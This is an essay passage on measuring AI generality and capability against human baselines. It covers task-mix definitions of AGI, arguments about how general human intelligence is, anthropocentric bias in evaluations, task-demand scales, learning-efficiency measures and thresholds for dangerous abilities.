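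The remedy is to specify the human baseline. A court that wants to know whether software could replace its interpreters can compare the software with certified interpreters who have dictionaries and the same recordings. Those interpreters do not need to represent humanity. Majumdar's own framework allows this, since a claim of generality becomes well defined once someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the resources.

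Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI. Suppose that AGI requires success on 99% of tasks, and that a system fails only at reading clocks. The system qualifies if clocks make up 0.9% of the tasks, but not if they make up 1.1%. Any pass mark has this weakness, so evaluators should publish the score and the mix of tasks along with the verdict.

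Removing people from the comparison also has a drawback, because the scores become harder to interpret. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* points out that a capability of 2.54, the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on one statistical scale, means little on its own, so it links such scores to levels of human expertise.

### How general people are

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people cannot perceive the abilities they lack. Walking feels easier than chess to people but is harder for computers, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox.

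Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen loses to the best programs, and it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people are bad at it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had rejected this view in December 2025, accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

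Both claims can be true. With enough paper, a person could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and play exactly as well as the program. But if the program examined ten million positions before each move, and the person took a minute over each, one move would take the person 19 years, which is far too slow for a tournament.

However, the Carlsen example shows a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many things they can learn. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet millions of people play it, and people wrote the programs that beat them. Human intelligence can be broad without being the best at anything. The objection is stronger against tests that include only human tasks, since they cannot detect abilities that people lack. A system that could navigate by echolocation, as bats do, would get no credit for it on an exam designed for human adults.

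Goldfeder and colleagues also think that AI should specialize, with separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real tasks often share patterns, and learning to read, for example, helps with both law and medicine.

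The group accepts that training on related tasks can help, though unrelated tasks can compete for a model's capacity. It also notes that some broad models send each input to a different specialized part. One product could therefore have one part for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, and developers could no longer use the slogan to decide what to build. GPT-6 Astra writes emails and also solves research-level mathematics, which suggests that a broad model can still excel at difficult tasks.

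### Bias in comparing people and machines

Evaluators can also underestimate an AI system because it isn't human. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against treating every failure as a lack of ability and against dismissing a success because the system used an unfamiliar method.

Unequal test conditions can cause the first mistake. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man near the doors carries are heavy". But the people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

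The way a tester asks a question can also add its own difficulty. A tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

Some failures reflect how much computation the model was allowed. In a 2025 experiment, a model had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps, but favoured the right answer, "glow sticks", when given more steps.

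Explanations like these could excuse almost any failure, so they need testing too. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools.

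Millière and Rathkopf think counting could explain the gap. One way to check is to give a model a tool that counts. If its score recovers, counting was the obstacle. This would support the view that the model can reason by analogy, but it wouldn't help a user who works with unfamiliar sequences and whose model has no such tool.

The second mistake would be to deny that a model can add just because it doesn't carry digits as a schoolchild does. For Millière and Rathkopf, the test is whether the method works on new sums. A general method passes even if no person has ever added that way, while a table of memorized sums fails because it covers only the sums in it.

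Evaluators may also compare machines with an idealized picture of people, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how evaluators testing grammar might expect a model to be almost perfect before crediting it with human-like knowledge, while ignoring the mistakes people make. Testing people on the same sentences under the same conditions would show how often they get them wrong.

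Evaluators can still use human abilities as a reference. Millière and Rathkopf would start with a list of human abilities to look for, then revise it as researchers learn how the models work. The final categories might have no human equivalent. They also warn against overcorrecting, since a model can pass a test, as well as fail it, for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Some exams designed for people, for example, are not valid tests of a machine.

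### What the comparison encourages

Anyone who chooses which traits to measure also decides which ones matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health because both words imply a judgement about what is desirable. They criticize definitions that treat this judgement as purely technical. One of their examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which makes no reference to people, so leaving people out of a definition doesn't make it neutral.

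OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, so it clearly depends on value judgments. If only paid work counts, the test includes a nanny's care for a child but not the same care from a parent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such definitions reduce complicated social and scientific questions to economic ones.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives determine what researchers aim for. Sara Hooker has argued, for instance, that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips good at parallel processing had become widely available. Today, high scores on popular tests attract money and publicity, whether or not the tests measure anything useful. Blili-Hamelin's group suspects the same is true of the ARC puzzles, although their makers wanted to encourage new approaches.

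In 2022 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned of a "Turing trap". A machine that closely imitates a worker can replace that worker, who then loses bargaining power, whereas a machine that does what people can't makes their work more valuable. Imitation also limits how much machines can improve people's lives. Brynjolfsson argues that if inventors had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free time but no vaccines.

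A score for likeness to humans can miss what an AI system adds to their work. If a radiologist finds 90 of 100 tumours and an AI system finds 85, for example, the system ranks second. But if there are only two tumours that both miss, together they find 98. A perfect imitation of the radiologist would find only the same 90.

However, hospitals need to know both numbers, and the radiologist's score is a human baseline. Romero and colleagues consider comparisons with people critical for judging which tasks AI could automate and for informing policymakers about risks. Courts need them too, because if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, one relevant question is whether a careful driver would have stopped in time.

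Researchers can compare a system with people without trying to make it resemble them. Brynjolfsson himself co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", which grades AI against a well-educated adult. The objection is stronger when companies compete for the highest score, because the measure then becomes the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones. If the field needs a shared aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. A radiology system would serve that aim by finding more tumours, not by matching a radiologist's mistakes.

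### The word "superhuman"

In September 2023 the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that the label "superhuman" devalues human agency and hides the difference between conscious minds and the tools people built to imitate them.

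One reply is that a claim about tasks need not be a claim about worth. A crane lifts far more than any person can, but people don't think less of builders for it. Stockfish is superhuman at chess in the same limited sense. Vallor similarly distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being more than human. Most definitions of superintelligence concern only the former, and several explicitly leave consciousness aside.

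Vallor's worry makes more sense when a task score stands in for a whole job. If a hospital compares nurses with software by counting completed forms and correct doses, the software may score higher. Managers may then cut nurses whose work also included calming frightened patients, which the comparison left out. The managers would be mistaking the measured tasks for the whole job, and loose talk of "superhuman" AI makes that mistake easier.

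The description "superhuman at predicting protein structures" is accurate and insults nobody because it names the task. Such precision doesn't weaken warnings about AI, and Vallor shares the concern about unreliable systems in critical infrastructure and defence.

### Scales of task demand

An alternative is to measure how demanding each task is, then find out what level of demand a system can handle. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou and colleagues, does this with 18 scales. Eleven are for mental abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each level of quantitative reasoning.

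| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Name the capital of Japan |
| 1 | Say who has more apples, someone with seven or someone with five |
| 2 | Find the price of a 50-dollar shirt with 20% off |
| 3 | Work out how long 100 bacteria take to become 10,000 if they double every 30 minutes |
| 4 | Use calculus to find the volume of a solid made by rotating the region between two curves |
| 5 or above | Build a model of stock-market trends that allows for the economy, investors' mood and world politics |

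Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, where each number is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on those scales, the system will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2. If the second demand were 1, it would probably succeed. Comparing totals would suggest success even on the original question, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5.

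The scales also separate hard questions from long ones. A system that gets 95% of simple sums right will get all ten sums in a set right only about 60% of the time. If a tester marks the set as a single question, the system will look bad at arithmetic, although each sum is as easy as before. Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the time the question takes and leave its demand for quantitative reasoning unchanged.

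This helps explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90% on an easier test and below 15% on a harder one, even if both are described as reasoning tests.

### How human judgement returns

People play a large part in making these scales. Zhou and colleagues began with a list of abilities inspired by research on people, animals and AI, and wanted each ability to be meaningful to human readers. But they chose scales that suit machines as well as people, and they think concepts such as working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI.

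The levels themselves are based on human ability. As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level $l$, which means one in ten at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The examples do not always fit this rule. Working out 20% off a 50-dollar shirt is probably too easy for level 2, since far more than one adult in ten can surely do it.

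Five of the researchers also applied the scales to a sample of 900 questions, with three rating each question. They sometimes disagreed because of language, culture, gaps in knowledge or apparent tiredness, and they met to settle the larger differences. They then compared their agreed ratings with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The agreement index averaged 0.86, where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, nearly 290,000 ratings in total. Human judgement shaped these ratings too, through the written scales and their examples.

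Romero and colleagues want to make the human reference more exact. They define a question's difficulty as

$$L=-\log_B p$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and $B$ sets the size of each step. If $B$ is 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer has a difficulty of 3.

Nobody has tested a globally representative sample on these questions, so the researchers start with results from a narrower group, such as schoolchildren, and ask a language model to adjust them for age, education, language, forgetting and other differences. The model's estimates about people become part of the scale used to measure models. Romero and colleagues checked the method by using results from part of a sample to predict results for the whole sample. They report low errors for the best version, but extrapolating from one sample to all of humanity is a much larger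 step.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* judges the worldwide estimates too fragile to use for now. It instead uses a more modest reference point, the results of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 mathematics and science questions from an international school study. By mid-2024, language models had overtaken a student at roughly the 80th percentile in every ability for which the data allowed a comparison.

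At least one model has since passed level 5 on every group of scales. No question in the set is rated above level 5, so scores beyond that depend on how reliably a model answers questions within its reach. The questions are all in text, and the models had no external tools.

Harder questions could extend the scales, but eventually nobody would be able to answer them. Under the rule of thumb, about eight people in the world could answer a question at level 10, and the expected number at level 11 would be less than one. Levels beyond that could describe only how much a task requires, with nobody to calibrate them against.

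The scales are useful despite their human origins. Romero and colleagues compare them to horsepower, which James Watt used to rate engines by comparing them with working horses. Engineers kept using the unit for machines far stronger than any horse. In the same way, human judgement can set the marks on a scale without limiting what the scale measures.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the idea is

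$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average of }\frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

The average covers a chosen range of tasks. Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same standard in a new board game with a difficulty of 10, and both begin with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The system that needs 4 units of practice scores 2, while the one that needs 99 units scores 0.1.

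Counting prior knowledge is essential. Otherwise, a model that had memorized the game in training would seem to learn it instantly, because it would need no practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a similar goal, which they call "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could learn useful tasks that are beyond them. They would measure progress by the speed of learning, because the list of skills to test would be endless. They reject Chollet's advice to compare progress specifically with human intelligence.

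Their definition nevertheless requires a system to "exceed humans", so somebody has to choose which humans. It also requires tasks outside the human range to have utility, a term the group deliberately leaves undefined. Deciding what is useful is the kind of value judgement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to discuss openly.

Chollet's measure depends on similar choices. Someone has to select the tasks and decide which prior knowledge is fair to assume. The ARC puzzles, for example, assume basic ideas such as objects and counting, which nearly all people share. Someone must also choose the unit of efficiency, which can change the result. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on moves but not on cost.

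Learning efficiency is most informative when nobody can predict what work a system will face. It matters less to a warehouse owner whose robot practised a million times in simulation, provided the robot now stacks boxes safely.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Some safety decisions depend only on a narrow question, such as whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon. Setting a threshold for one dangerous ability avoids having to weigh it against others.

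The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold of this kind. A model reaches it if it gives a novice with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat. The fixed date, like the 2010 date in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, keeps the standard from changing.

This measurement includes people because the danger comes from what they could do with the system. Evaluators could give two groups of 50 novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, and let only one group use the AI. If three succeeded without it and 12 with it, the success rate would have risen from 6% to 24%. Comparing the AI with professional virologists could miss this effect, because a system less able than any of them might still teach a beginner a great deal.

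A model reaches another of the framework's thresholds, for AI research, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. This threshold explicitly uses a human yardstick to measure something that has no obvious unit.

Evaluators can test for other dangers with less comparison to people. To find out whether a system can break into a well-defended computer network, they can build a copy of such a network and have the system attack it, though they still have to decide what counts as well defended.

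Thresholds protect only against dangers that someone has anticipated. A company that tests for weapons and hacking may overlook a system's skill at manipulating people. Even a good test doesn't settle how much help is too much. In the example of the novices, a rise from 6% to 24% might be welcome for a harmless task but intolerable for making a pathogen.
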